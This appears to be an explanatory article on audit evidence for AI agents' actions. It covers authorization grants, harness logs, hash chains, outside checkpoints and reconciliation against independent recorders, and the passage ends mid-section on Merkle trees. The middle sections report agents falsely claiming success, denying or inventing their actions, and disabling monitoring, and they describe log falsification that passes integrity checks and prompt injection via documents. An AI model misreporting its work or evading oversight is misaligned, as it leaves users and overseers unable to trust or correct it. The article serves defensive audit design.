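# Audit evidence for the actions of AI agents: authority, effects, assurance claims and independent verification

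## What an audit of an agent's action has to establish

An AI agent is an AI model, with its surrounding software, that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, moving money, changing records and deleting files. Audit evidence for these actions is the records that let an outsider later work out what an agent did, on whose authority, and with what result. People look for such evidence mostly when something has gone wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes typical scenarios. In one, a coding agent deletes a production database and investigators have to find out whether a human approved it. In another, one organisation's agent hands a task to another's, harm follows, and the two organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised the action.

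Auditing software from its logs is an old practice, but with agents, more can happen between an instruction and the action that follows it. In a conventional payment system, programmers set the steps and permissions in advance. An agent's model chooses steps as it works, and the agent may request new permissions or pass part of the task to another agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, points out that traditional logs typically capture only the last event in this sequence ("payment executed"), without the wishes, approvals and delegations that led to it.

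### One email, from request to delivery

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example with invented records. A firm, the *operator*, runs a document agent that may read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy P-7 allows an external email with an attachment only if a person has already approved a permission that names that recipient and that file.

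On 4 March 2026 a user with the account name alvarez asks the agent to send a document to an address outside the firm. Alvarez is the *principal*, the person on whose authority the agent acts. The request goes to the *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The harness passes the request to the model with other context, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps.

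The model outputs a structured request that names a tool, send_email, and its arguments. Nothing has left the firm yet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its documentation that a model never runs anything on its own. Other code carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, also forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, so that hostile text in its input cannot lead it to disclose them. The recipient and the file are the *effect-setting arguments* here, the values that determine what the action does. The records identify the file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

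The harness also needs a *grant*, a permission that an authorization server issues and records. A click in the agent's own chat window would be only a confirmation, which the agent's side records. At 10:02:11 the authorization server logs that alvarez approved grant g-5531 for this recipient and this file. At 10:02:14 an entry for the email is added to the agent log, with the grant number and the label tx-19. The label is a *correlation identifier*, which lets an auditor match records of one action across the systems that carry it. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the delivery with the recipient and a hash of the attachment that the gateway computed itself.

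The recipient's mail server creates another record outside the firm. The IETF mailing-list discussion *what's not a trace field* quotes the rule in the mail standard RFC 5321 that a server must insert a line of trace information at the beginning of each message it receives.

| Party | Part in the example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| User (principal) | Asks for the email and approves the grant | Request and replies in the chat interface |
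| Model | Proposes the tool call | None of its own; the harness saves its output, or does not |
| Harness | Carries out the call | Agent log |
| Authorization server | Issues the permission | Grant log |
| Mail gateway (target system) | Delivers the message | Delivery log |
| Recipient's mail server | Accepts the message | Trace line in the message |
| Firm (operator) | Sets up the agent and its rules | Configuration and policy text |

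Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reduce such an arrangement to four parts, S = (M, H, E, U): the model, which proposes actions; the harness, which mediates them; the environment, where they take effect; and the user or institution that delegates authority. People who are only affected by an action are outside the four, since an email can harm someone who neither authorised it nor operated anything. Zhu and Cai call an outcome "verifiable" only if it can be checked by evidence outside the model's own narrative. The gateway's entry meets that standard, unlike an agent's message that it has sent the document, because in the design that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, a service records the request as observed at its own boundary and does not copy the agent's account.

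### What the auditor asks

Suppose someone later disputes the recipient's identity. An auditor will want to know who, if anyone, permitted the email, whether it was sent, what caused the agent to send it, what changed as a result, and whether the records that answer these questions can be trusted.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An email may have a valid grant and never arrive. It may also arrive, with the right file at the permitted address, because a malicious sentence in a document the agent read prompted it to send the email. The grant log would look the same if alvarez had asked for the email. *Agent Flight Recorder* treats this as a separate problem, in which investigators must trace which retrieved text influenced which action. As for what changed, a delivery log shows that a message reached a certain server, but not whether anybody read the attachment.

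An answer to one of these questions therefore helps with the others only if the records are linked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says an action record should link the initiating request, the scope of the permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched, the time, and any validation or escalation. It adds that an auditor needs policy versions, credential scopes, and the versions of the model and harness, while a person affected by the action should see only the part that concerns them. In the email example, Zhao says that even good records could not establish what alvarez understood or intended, or who bears legal responsibility.

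### Accountability and the five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. *Accountability* is the goal, meaning that an outsider can establish whether the system kept to its policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. *Auditability* is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even excellent auditors can still get no answer if the agent's log never stored recipients. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses auditability in much the same sense, to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify actions during and after execution. It asks developers to build the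 logging, and deployers to configure and protect it.

Nian and colleagues' headline claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Given their definitions, this is close to true by construction. The more informative part is their account of what auditability requires, which they derive from the form of a defensible verdict:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the guarantee protecting the supporting record. Each corresponds to one of five dimensions.

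*Action recoverability* fills s. It requires the record to include the relevant actions, with enough fields to reconstruct them. For example, if a log shows that an agent called a database but omits both the query and the data returned, the action is recorded, but nobody can recover from the log what the agent looked up.

*Lifecycle coverage* fills c and concerns the phases around an action, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. For example, a policy check may have blocked the agent's first email before the agent changed the content and a person approved the second attempt. If the record holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the rule. Coverage is hard to measure because a phase missing from the record may not have happened or may have gone unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each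 phase but leave the problem open.

*Policy checkability*, for ν, concerns whether the record contains the fields that the rule mentions. P-7 refers to a recipient and a file. If no surviving entry identifies the recipient, nobody can tell from the record whether the email complied, however long the log is. Nian and colleagues prove that when every relevant entry lacks a field the rule requires, the result is "undecidable". They confine the dimension to structural rules, which a machine can check. This excludes a rule such as "The email must disclose no identifying information", because compliance depends on what the text means.

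*Responsibility attribution* concerns the *delegation chain*, the sequence of parties through which authority passed to the agent that acted. Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, that agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. If the airline's booking is the only surviving record, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

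*Evidence integrity*, for σ, means that nobody could have altered the record without detection. A log in an ordinary database table doesn't meet this requirement, even if every entry is correct, because an administrator can edit it without leaving a trace.

Nian and colleagues argue that these five suffice because other candidates either reduce to one of them (timeliness belongs to policy checkability) or, like privacy, constrain how one collects evidence. They also treat integrity as the foundation for the other four. The argument is persuasive for the slots of the verdict, but it leaves a gap in the last one. Their integrity scale grades protection against later change, so a false entry earns the top grade if the harness signs it when writing it. They measure action recoverability as the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, but the total number of relevant actions cannot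 be determined from the record alone.

### Before, during and after a run

Evidence also differs by when it arises. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, distinguishes three states of information: PRE, the declared configuration before a run; LIVE, the growing part of the record while the agent works; and POST, the finished record. Before the run, an auditor can check whether the configuration gives the agent more privileges than its task needs. During the run, the auditor can ask whether a failure is developing, while there is still time to act. Afterwards, the auditor can ask whether the run failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault.

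In the email example, the configuration includes a tool manifest, which lists the tools the agent may call. It allows send_email with no limit on the recipient's domain, and it sets up an approval step. An auditor can conclude that the agent has excessive privilege, because it can email any address although its task involves a single outside lawyer. Only a record of the run can show which emails the agent sent in March, because a configuration doesn't record transmissions. The approval step in the settings also doesn't show that anyone approved anything.

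Financial auditors also distinguish between a control that exists and a control that worked. In Australia's version of the international standard ISA 315, the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* states that evidence of a manual control at one point in time is not evidence that it operated effectively at other times in the period. The same passage allows a partial exception for automated controls, where the auditor may test the general IT controls that keep the automation running consistently. By analogy, a firm whose gateway automatically rejects any email without a grant could partly establish that the control worked by showing that the rule was in force all month and that nobody was able to switch it off. This would still require evidence about the whole month, which a copy of the settings file does not provide.

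During a run, software that intercepts a tool call before it takes effect can store the exact arguments, the policy decision and the approval while all three exist. An investigator who arrives the next day can combine the surviving records of several systems, including some that the harness did not observe. But as Nian and colleagues stress, the investigator cannot add fields that nobody captured or retroactively strengthen a log's protection.

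### Occurrence and completeness

A finished record can include entries that don't belong or omit ones that do. Auditors of company accounts call the corresponding requirements *occurrence* and *completeness*. Under ISA 315, occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events happened and pertain to the entity, and completeness means that everything that should have been recorded has been. An invented sale breaches the first requirement, and a purchase the bookkeeper left out breaches the second.

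Occurrence fails when an agent's log contains an email that was never sent, which can happen without deceit. The agent's entry for tx-19 is timestamped one second before the gateway's delivery. If the connection had dropped in that second, a harness that writes its entry before it knows the outcome would have recorded an email that reached nobody. Occurrence also requires that events "pertain to the entity", so an entry fails if it attributes to the agent a real message that a colleague sent by hand from a shared account.

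Completeness fails when the agent sends an email that its log doesn't record. In one of Zhao's variations, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The log is incomplete if the agent sent the fourth, but it may be complete if a person sent it from the same account. To tell which happened, the auditor needs more evidence, such as the gateway's record of which client program connected.

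The auditor tests occurrence by tracing each entry in the agent log to a matching delivery at the mail gateway, and completeness by tracing each delivery back to the log, much as auditors of accounts trace third parties' confirmations into the books. Comparing the records both ways is called *reconciliation*. It needs a second record that the agent's side did not write, because no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody entered there. Reconciliation also covers only the routes that the second record covers. If the agent could also upload the document to a website, an exact match between the agent log and the gateway's records would not show whether it had done so.

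## Who wrote the record

Who wrote a record affects what it can prove. In the email example, an auditor may find three accounts of one delivery: the agent's chat message telling alvarez that it sent the document, the harness's entry tx-19 in the agent log, and the mail gateway's delivery entry. These accounts don't deserve equal weight, even if all three agree.

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence, because a model can generate the sentence "I sent the document" whether or not any tool ran. The harness log is stronger, because ordinary code writes it while carrying out the tool calls and receiving their results. But the harness belongs to the operator, who may be a party to a dispute, and it can record its own actions incorrectly. The strongest evidence is a record kept outside the agent and the harness, ideally by an *independent writer*, a party that records what passes through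 it and is not controlled by the agent or the team that runs it. The gateway qualifies if a separate team administers it.

The ranking applies to passages rather than whole files, because a file can have several writers. A harness log also stores the agent's messages, so a line that reads "I sent the document" proves only that the model produced those words, not that it sent the document. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of who can check an agent's record, makes the same distinction.

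A stronger record may also cover less. The gateway's log contains neither alvarez's request nor the steps that led to the email, so an auditor still needs the harness log for those and must consider who wrote it.

### False reports by agents

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, gives an example of a "state false report" in which an email tool returns an error but the agent tells the user that the email was sent.

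In some real cases, agents have given false accounts of what they did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 OpenAI described a case in which an agent falsely denied its actions to its user. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects incidents with coding agents. In one, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reverted an unauthorised configuration change, although it had reverted nothing. In another, an agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere.

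Most false reports are less dramatic. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the tool records that preceded them. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted those records or went beyond what they supported. Agents that make such claims have often done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user never received the change. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. An email agent could attach the right file, send it to an outdated address and report success.

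Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the same behaviour under controlled conditions. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read in full, and checked the transcripts to see which files each agent had seen. A file counted as seen if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen every file.

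Counts based on user complaints probably understate how often agents misreport their actions, because they leave out false reports that users believed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 679 cases, 10.3% of its sample, in which users described an agent misstating its actions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions but counts a failure only where the developer objected.

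A more capable agent does not necessarily report its failures more reliably. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker one reported success 214 times and was wrong 118 times, but it also reported failure 142 times. The stronger one reported success 331 times, was wrong 64 times, and never reported failure. An auditor therefore cannot discount every agent's claims of success by the same amount. Independent checks may help more. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the rate of false success claims was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% in settings without one. The settings come from different domains of one benchmark, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

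Researchers caught many of these false reports by reading the harness's transcript, which is a good reason to rank it above the agent's account. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something, but it never effectively erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. However, METR relied on its own tests and on companies' disclosures, and an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in such a list.

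### The harness as the only writer

The harness log would be enough if someone could check it. Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's codex and Google's gemini-cli, for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that produced it. They found none, and in all sixteen the harness was the only writer. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the same software computes. The other thirteen kept no comparable log.

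A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the work, also found no such record, and reached the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases. Human annotators checked only other properties of the frameworks, so the finding rests on the two models. The finding applies to the frameworks as their developers publish them, and a firm can still put a mail gateway or another recorder around any of them.

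Harness logs lose content even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model to send just one. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. SWE-agent handles calls with an unrecognised argument in much the same way. In 28 unmodified runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, of which 37, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. An auditor relying on these records would be misled about what the model had first attempted, even though each record looked complete and every line in it could be true.

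A hash chain makes later edits to a log detectable, but it does not show whether the log was accurate when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding tool aider, then modified aider to falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that all the tests now passed, which the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

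### What readers could tell from the record

The Hearsay benchmark tests whether an auditor can spot such problems by reading carefully. It ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) twice on each of fourteen short programming tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreate failures from production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software faults.

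Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro served as examiners. For each run, the examiner received the harness's record and two items from the benchmark itself, the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. It had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, judge whether the agent had fixed it, and decide whether someone had altered the record. It also had to quote the passages it relied on. A panel of 33 volunteers repeated parts of the exercise.

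| Reader | Named the fault | Noticed an altered record | Called a clean record altered | Overrated its corroboration by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 46 points |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | not measured |

The first column shows that harness records are useful. With only the final code, the examiners named the fault in at most 17% of runs. The exact scores depend on the grading. Three models graded the answers by majority vote, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also an examiner. It was the strictest grader, and on its verdicts alone the examiners would have scored 72%, 49% and 59%.

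To test whether models notice altered records, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made one change in a copy of each. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one for something that never happened. Gemini noticed most of the altered copies but also called two in five clean records altered. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling the two apart, but it still missed half of the alterations. The researchers had revised their method until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy with both versions side by side, so clumsier forgeries would presumably be easier to notice.

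The last column concerns how well readers judge their own evidence. Dai and colleagues counted a quoted passage as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had saved. By this lenient standard, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three examiners' citations were corroborated, but the examiners put the figures at 87%, 96% and 94%. Only 16–22% of the citations came from material written outside the harness, and all of these came from the two items from the benchmark. Someone who asks a model whether a log supports a conclusion should therefore expect an overconfident answer.

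Dai and colleagues also showed two of the examiners the falsely written aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records with an invented statement about passing tests, because the record contained no output from such a run. When they had asked it only what happened in the run, it had quoted the same statement as the agent's report every time. It was much worse at detecting missing replies, calling 7 of the 14 records with an omission unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did no better on omissions.

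### Why a better reader is not enough

A stronger model might notice more invented entries, because these can conflict with the rest of the record, but a clean omission leaves no conflict to find. Suppose an agent sends four emails in one run and its harness saves three, while in another run it sends only those three and the harness saves them all. If the two saved records are identical, any reader has to reach the same verdict on whether each is complete, and will be wrong about one of them. The runs differ only in the fourth email, which the harness didn't save, so a different writer would have to have recorded it.

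Giving the reader a second account is not enough either. When Dai and colleagues added an outside record to the examiners' material, the rate at which the examiners named the fault in the 140 runs changed by two points or less. The share of corroborated citations hardly changed, because most of what the examiners quoted from the outside record was again the agent's own words. A careful human comparison might do better, but the researchers automated the comparison instead of asking the examiners to search both accounts for alterations.

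### Reconciliation with a second writer

A harness can write anything in its log, but it must call the model to get the next step, and it must start a process or change a file to have an effect. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points.

1. At the model boundary, a proxy logs every request that the harness sends and every reply that the model returns. The harness has no other route to the model.
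2. At the environment boundary, the sandbox in which the agent works logs every process that starts and every file that changes.
3. Both recorders write to a ledger outside the harness's control, where they can add rows but not edit them. Another small program copies the harness's own record as it grows, so that a later edit to the file shows up.
4. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units, each of which is one message from the agent, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
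5. The script looks for every unit from the ledger in the harness's record. A unit that is missing there is an omission.
6. The script then looks for every unit from the harness's record in the ledger. A unit that is missing there is a fabrication or a rewrite.

Step 5 finds units in the ledger that are missing from the record, and step 6 finds units in the record that are missing from the ledger. Neither step requires anyone to judge whether an entry sounds plausible.

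Some mismatches have innocent causes. A harness may add its own notices, such as one that it did not execute an action, and these notices never pass through either boundary. The rules therefore include a short list of exemptions, which depend on an entry's place in the record rather than its wording, because a forger could copy the wording.

The same procedure works for the email example. The auditor first defines the scope, such as all external emails with attachments from the agent's account in March. The auditor then matches log entries with deliveries by recipient, attachment hash and time, and lists the unmatched items from both sides. Exemptions, which could include failed attempts that the gateway never received, must be set before anyone sees this list. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away an awkward mismatch.

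### How well the comparison worked

| Test | Falsehoods reported | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| aider wrote falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, records not used to write the rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the exemptions named beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, rules fixed before any record existed | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 test is the most convincing, because nobody could have fitted the rules to the records. The search for omissions found some in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches, since the checks flagged every clean record that Dai and colleagues compared with the ledger of an unrelated run. The researchers later ran the two remaining harnesses under the same rules, and the checks detected 52 of 56 alterations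 and flagged none of 56 clean records.

Most of the 37 false alarms in the DeepSeek test occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic has no counterpart for it. The researchers had exempted this case for one harness and later extended the exemption to two more. With every exemption in place, the checks flagged only one clean record, but the researchers had added some exemptions after reading these records. The original count of 37 is therefore a better guide to what an auditor would face with an unfamiliar log format.

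Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to get one fabrication past the checks in each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same record, and all passed, because the check tested only whether a unit occurred in the ledger, not how often. After the first 50 records, the researchers wrote a stricter rule that counts each ledger entry as support for only one occurrence, and it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. An email log has the same weakness if one genuine delivery can be used to verify two entries.

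A harness can also give the model and the auditor the same false information. In a further experiment, a program replaced the output of a failing test with a passing one before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's record. The environment side still had the test's exit code, the number with which a process signals success or failure. Checking that code exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs. Similarly, an email harness could return "sent" to the model after the gateway has refused the message, and the agent's report and the harness log would then contain the same error.

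### The operator and the limits of the ledger

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator who runs the sandbox is honest. The operator could edit the ledger, although the harness could not, so the ledger alone is not fully independent and is weak evidence in a dispute with the operator. The model provider's copy can fill part of this gap. The researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. The copies matched the ledger byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same findings from either source. Such copies may be incomplete, though. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. A provider's copy also covers only model traffic, so it cannot confirm what the harness did with a reply.

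The experiments are also narrow, involving one operator and five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes each. An agent that works for days across email, banking and customer records has many more boundaries, and a recorder would have to cover each one. Storage is a smaller obstacle. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much.

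Some content never enters the ledger. The search for fabrications skips the prompts that a harness writes, because no outside party witnesses them, so a false user instruction inserted there would go undetected. For a run's final tool output, the ledger records an exit code but not the text. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "failed" to "passed" in the run's final output. If an agent's last act is to send an email, that output is the mail tool's response, and an auditor who doubts it has to check the gateway's log.

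## Unaltered, true and complete are different properties of a log

Zhao notes that operators often offer a signed, tamper-evident log as an audit trail. Such a log can show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the harness wrote it or that the harness recorded every action.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Most agent logs protected by hashes use SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who keeps only the hash of a file can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

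Hashes match only if the data is in exactly the same form each time. If two programs store the same log entry with its fields in a different order, the hashes differ even though the content is the same. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format submitted to the IETF, therefore prescribes one way of writing out each entry before hashing it.

A hash chain links the entries of a log by feeding the previous hash into the next one:

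Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, Hᵢ is the hash stored with it, and H₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the document agent's log has three entries:

- e₁: the agent reads a document. H₁ = hash(H₀, e₁)
- e₂: the agent emails it to an outside address. H₂ = hash(H₁, e₂)
- e₃: the agent sends alvarez a summary. H₃ = hash(H₂, e₃)

To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the start and compares them with the stored ones. If an administrator has changed the recipient in e₂ and nothing else, the recomputed H₂ does not match. The administrator could replace H₂ as well, but then H₃ would not match.

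The last entry has the least protection, because no later entry depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested a chain in which each entry stores only its predecessor's hash. In a log of 10,000 events, the check caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested and missed only those at the last entry.

An administrator can also recompute every hash from H₂ onwards, which requires write access but no secret. The auditor then finds a consistent chain that contains a false recipient.

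Now suppose the harness sends the email but never writes e₂. The log contains only two entries, one for reading the document and one for the summary, and the summary's hash is hash(H₁, e₃). The chain is consistent because the harness built it without the email.

### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. An intruder who lacks the private key can recompute the chain but cannot sign the new hashes.

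The operator usually has the key, though, and can sign a rewritten chain as easily as the original. In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key. Sharif argues that the signatures stop even the storage system from changing records unnoticed, but this holds only if whoever controls the storage cannot also use that key, and even then a signed entry may be false.

The time in a log entry comes from the writer's own clock, so the writer can backdate it. For a trusted timestamp, the operator sends a hash of the data to a separate timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both. The signed timestamp shows that the data existed no later than that time. A timestamp of 4 March on the entry for tx-19 would show that the firm did not invent the entry in April, but it would not show that the email left at 10:02. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026),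 a proposal for anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, similarly describes hash anchoring as proof of existence and integrity, and leaves identity and authorisation to other controls.

An outside clock also helps when someone steals a signing key, because the thief can put any date in a forged record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore proposes judging such records by the time a public log added them, which the thief cannot backdate.

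### Checkpoints held by another party

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash with the number of entries it covers, such as (3, H₃). Suppose the firm gives this checkpoint to an outside auditor on 4 March and rewrites the log on 10 March. The rewritten chain is consistent and has valid signatures, but its third hash is no longer H₃. The auditor needs to keep only a few dozen bytes and can wait to see the log until there is a dispute.

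A checkpoint would not reveal the email that the harness never logged. The auditor would have received a checkpoint for only two entries, and those entries would continue to match it.

| What happened to the email's entry | Recomputing the chain | Comparing with an earlier outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited it later | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Someone edited it, then rebuilt and re-signed the chain | Match | Mismatch |
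| The harness never wrote it | Match | Match |

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested this by creating a second, internally consistent version of a log. The verifier detected the substitution at all ten positions when it had an outside checkpoint, and never without one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, also needs an outside copy of the latest hash to detect a privileged user's rewrite of the whole log, so it lets operators fetch that hash and store it elsewhere. The 28 false records from the previous section, which passed their own hash check, would also have matched any checkpoint, because the harness falsified them when they were written.

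A checkpoint can still narrow down the explanations for a gap. In Zhao's example, the agent log has no entry for the fourth email, yet the log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so someone may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain. A checkpoint from just after the fourth delivery that matched the log would make a later deletion very unlikely, though it would not show who sent the email.

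A checkpoint covers only the entries that exist when someone takes it, so later entries can be changed without detection until the next checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* models an agent that produces one event per second and publishes a checkpoint on a blockchain every 100 events, which leaves a window of up to 100 seconds. For 100,000 events, the projected cost is $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. More frequent checkpoints shorten the window but don't make entries trustworthy once an intruder controls the machine that writes them.

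*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends write-once storage rather than a blockchain for internal audits, and a timestamping authority or public log where the parties have agreed on one beforehand. A blockchain is most useful to organisations that have not agreed on any neutral party. In every case somebody must also keep the log itself, because lost entries cannot be recovered from a 32-byte hash.

Some deletions are legitimate, such as when a person exercises a right to have their data erased. In Sharif's format, a marker then replaces the entry and keeps its original hash, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers only a hash of the sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content without breaking the chain. Either way, an auditor can confirm that an entry existed but may no longer be able to see the recipient it named.

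### Verifiable Agent Insurance

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which both users and a blockchain hold checkpoints. An agent's provider promises something a program can check, such as that the agent will email only addresses on a fixed list, and deposits money to back the promise. A user who suspects a violation files a claim, and an independent verifier examines the agent's record and decides whether the user gets paid.

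The provider stores the full record. After every entry, the recording software signs a checkpoint and sends it to the user. It also publishes checkpoints on Base, a low-cost blockchain network, by default after ten new entries or 30 seconds. When a user files a claim, the provider has three days to hand over the record. If it hands over nothing, or a record that doesn't match the checkpoints, the verifier rules for the user. A provider therefore can't avoid a payout by losing the evidence, but a payout doesn't prove that the agent broke its promise.

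The researchers filed 16 claims on the live network. Two of them concerned a file that the agent had written outside its permitted folder. In both cases the provider deleted the entry before publishing any checkpoint that covered it, so the blockchain copy alone was not enough to show the violation. The verifier found against the provider only when it also had the user's own checkpoint.

| When the software publishes checkpoints | Fee per session (Hermes / OpenClaw) | Average wait until a checkpoint covers an entry | Longest wait (Hermes) |
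|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 entries or 30 seconds | 0.51¢ / 0.38¢ | 12.5 s / 12.3 s | 33.9 s |
| Every 30 entries or 60 seconds | 0.38¢ / 0.24¢ | 11.3 s / 10.9 s | 41.4 s |
| Only at the end | 0.09¢ / 0.09¢ | 12.0 s / 11.1 s | 46.8 s |

Hermes and OpenClaw are the two harnesses in the test. The average waits hardly differ because the sessions were short, with 20 file writes and one pause of 35 seconds. In a session of several hours, publishing only at the end would leave the early entries exposed for hours unless the user kept checkpoints. With OpenClaw, checkpoints added only 49 milliseconds per tool call, about 1.3% of the time a call typically took. The verifier checked a record of 10,000 entries in 0.3 seconds.

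Hua and colleagues also tried to prevent omissions. Normally the software records a tool call after it returns, so a provider could run the call and drop the entry. To prevent this, the software first signs an announcement of each call, and runs the call only after the user's program has stored the announcement. They assume, however, that the provider has installed their software unmodified on every path to a tool. A provider that adds an unrecorded path for sending email can still leave those emails out of the log.

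Even intact records often lacked the information needed to judge whether a promise had been kept. Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. On a customer-service benchmark, the rates for two models were only 16% and 19%, mainly because customers gave their approval in conversation and the harness did not save it as a separate record. When the researchers changed the harness to save approvals separately, the rates rose to 63% and 58%.

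Numbering can also reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic logging, recorders number the events on each channel they watch, such as tool calls and messages between agents. If entry 18 disappears, there is a gap between entries 17 and 19. This works only if the recorder numbers an event before anyone can drop it. A harness that skips both the event and the number leaves no gap, so *HANSARD* relies on recorders that the agent cannot steer. Numbering cannot reveal omissions on channels without a recorder.

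### Merkle trees and the local log of *Right to History*

To check one entry against H₃, an auditor needs the whole chain. A Merkle tree makes this cheaper. With four entries, the software first computes a hash of each entry, which gives a, b, c and d. It then combines them in pairs:

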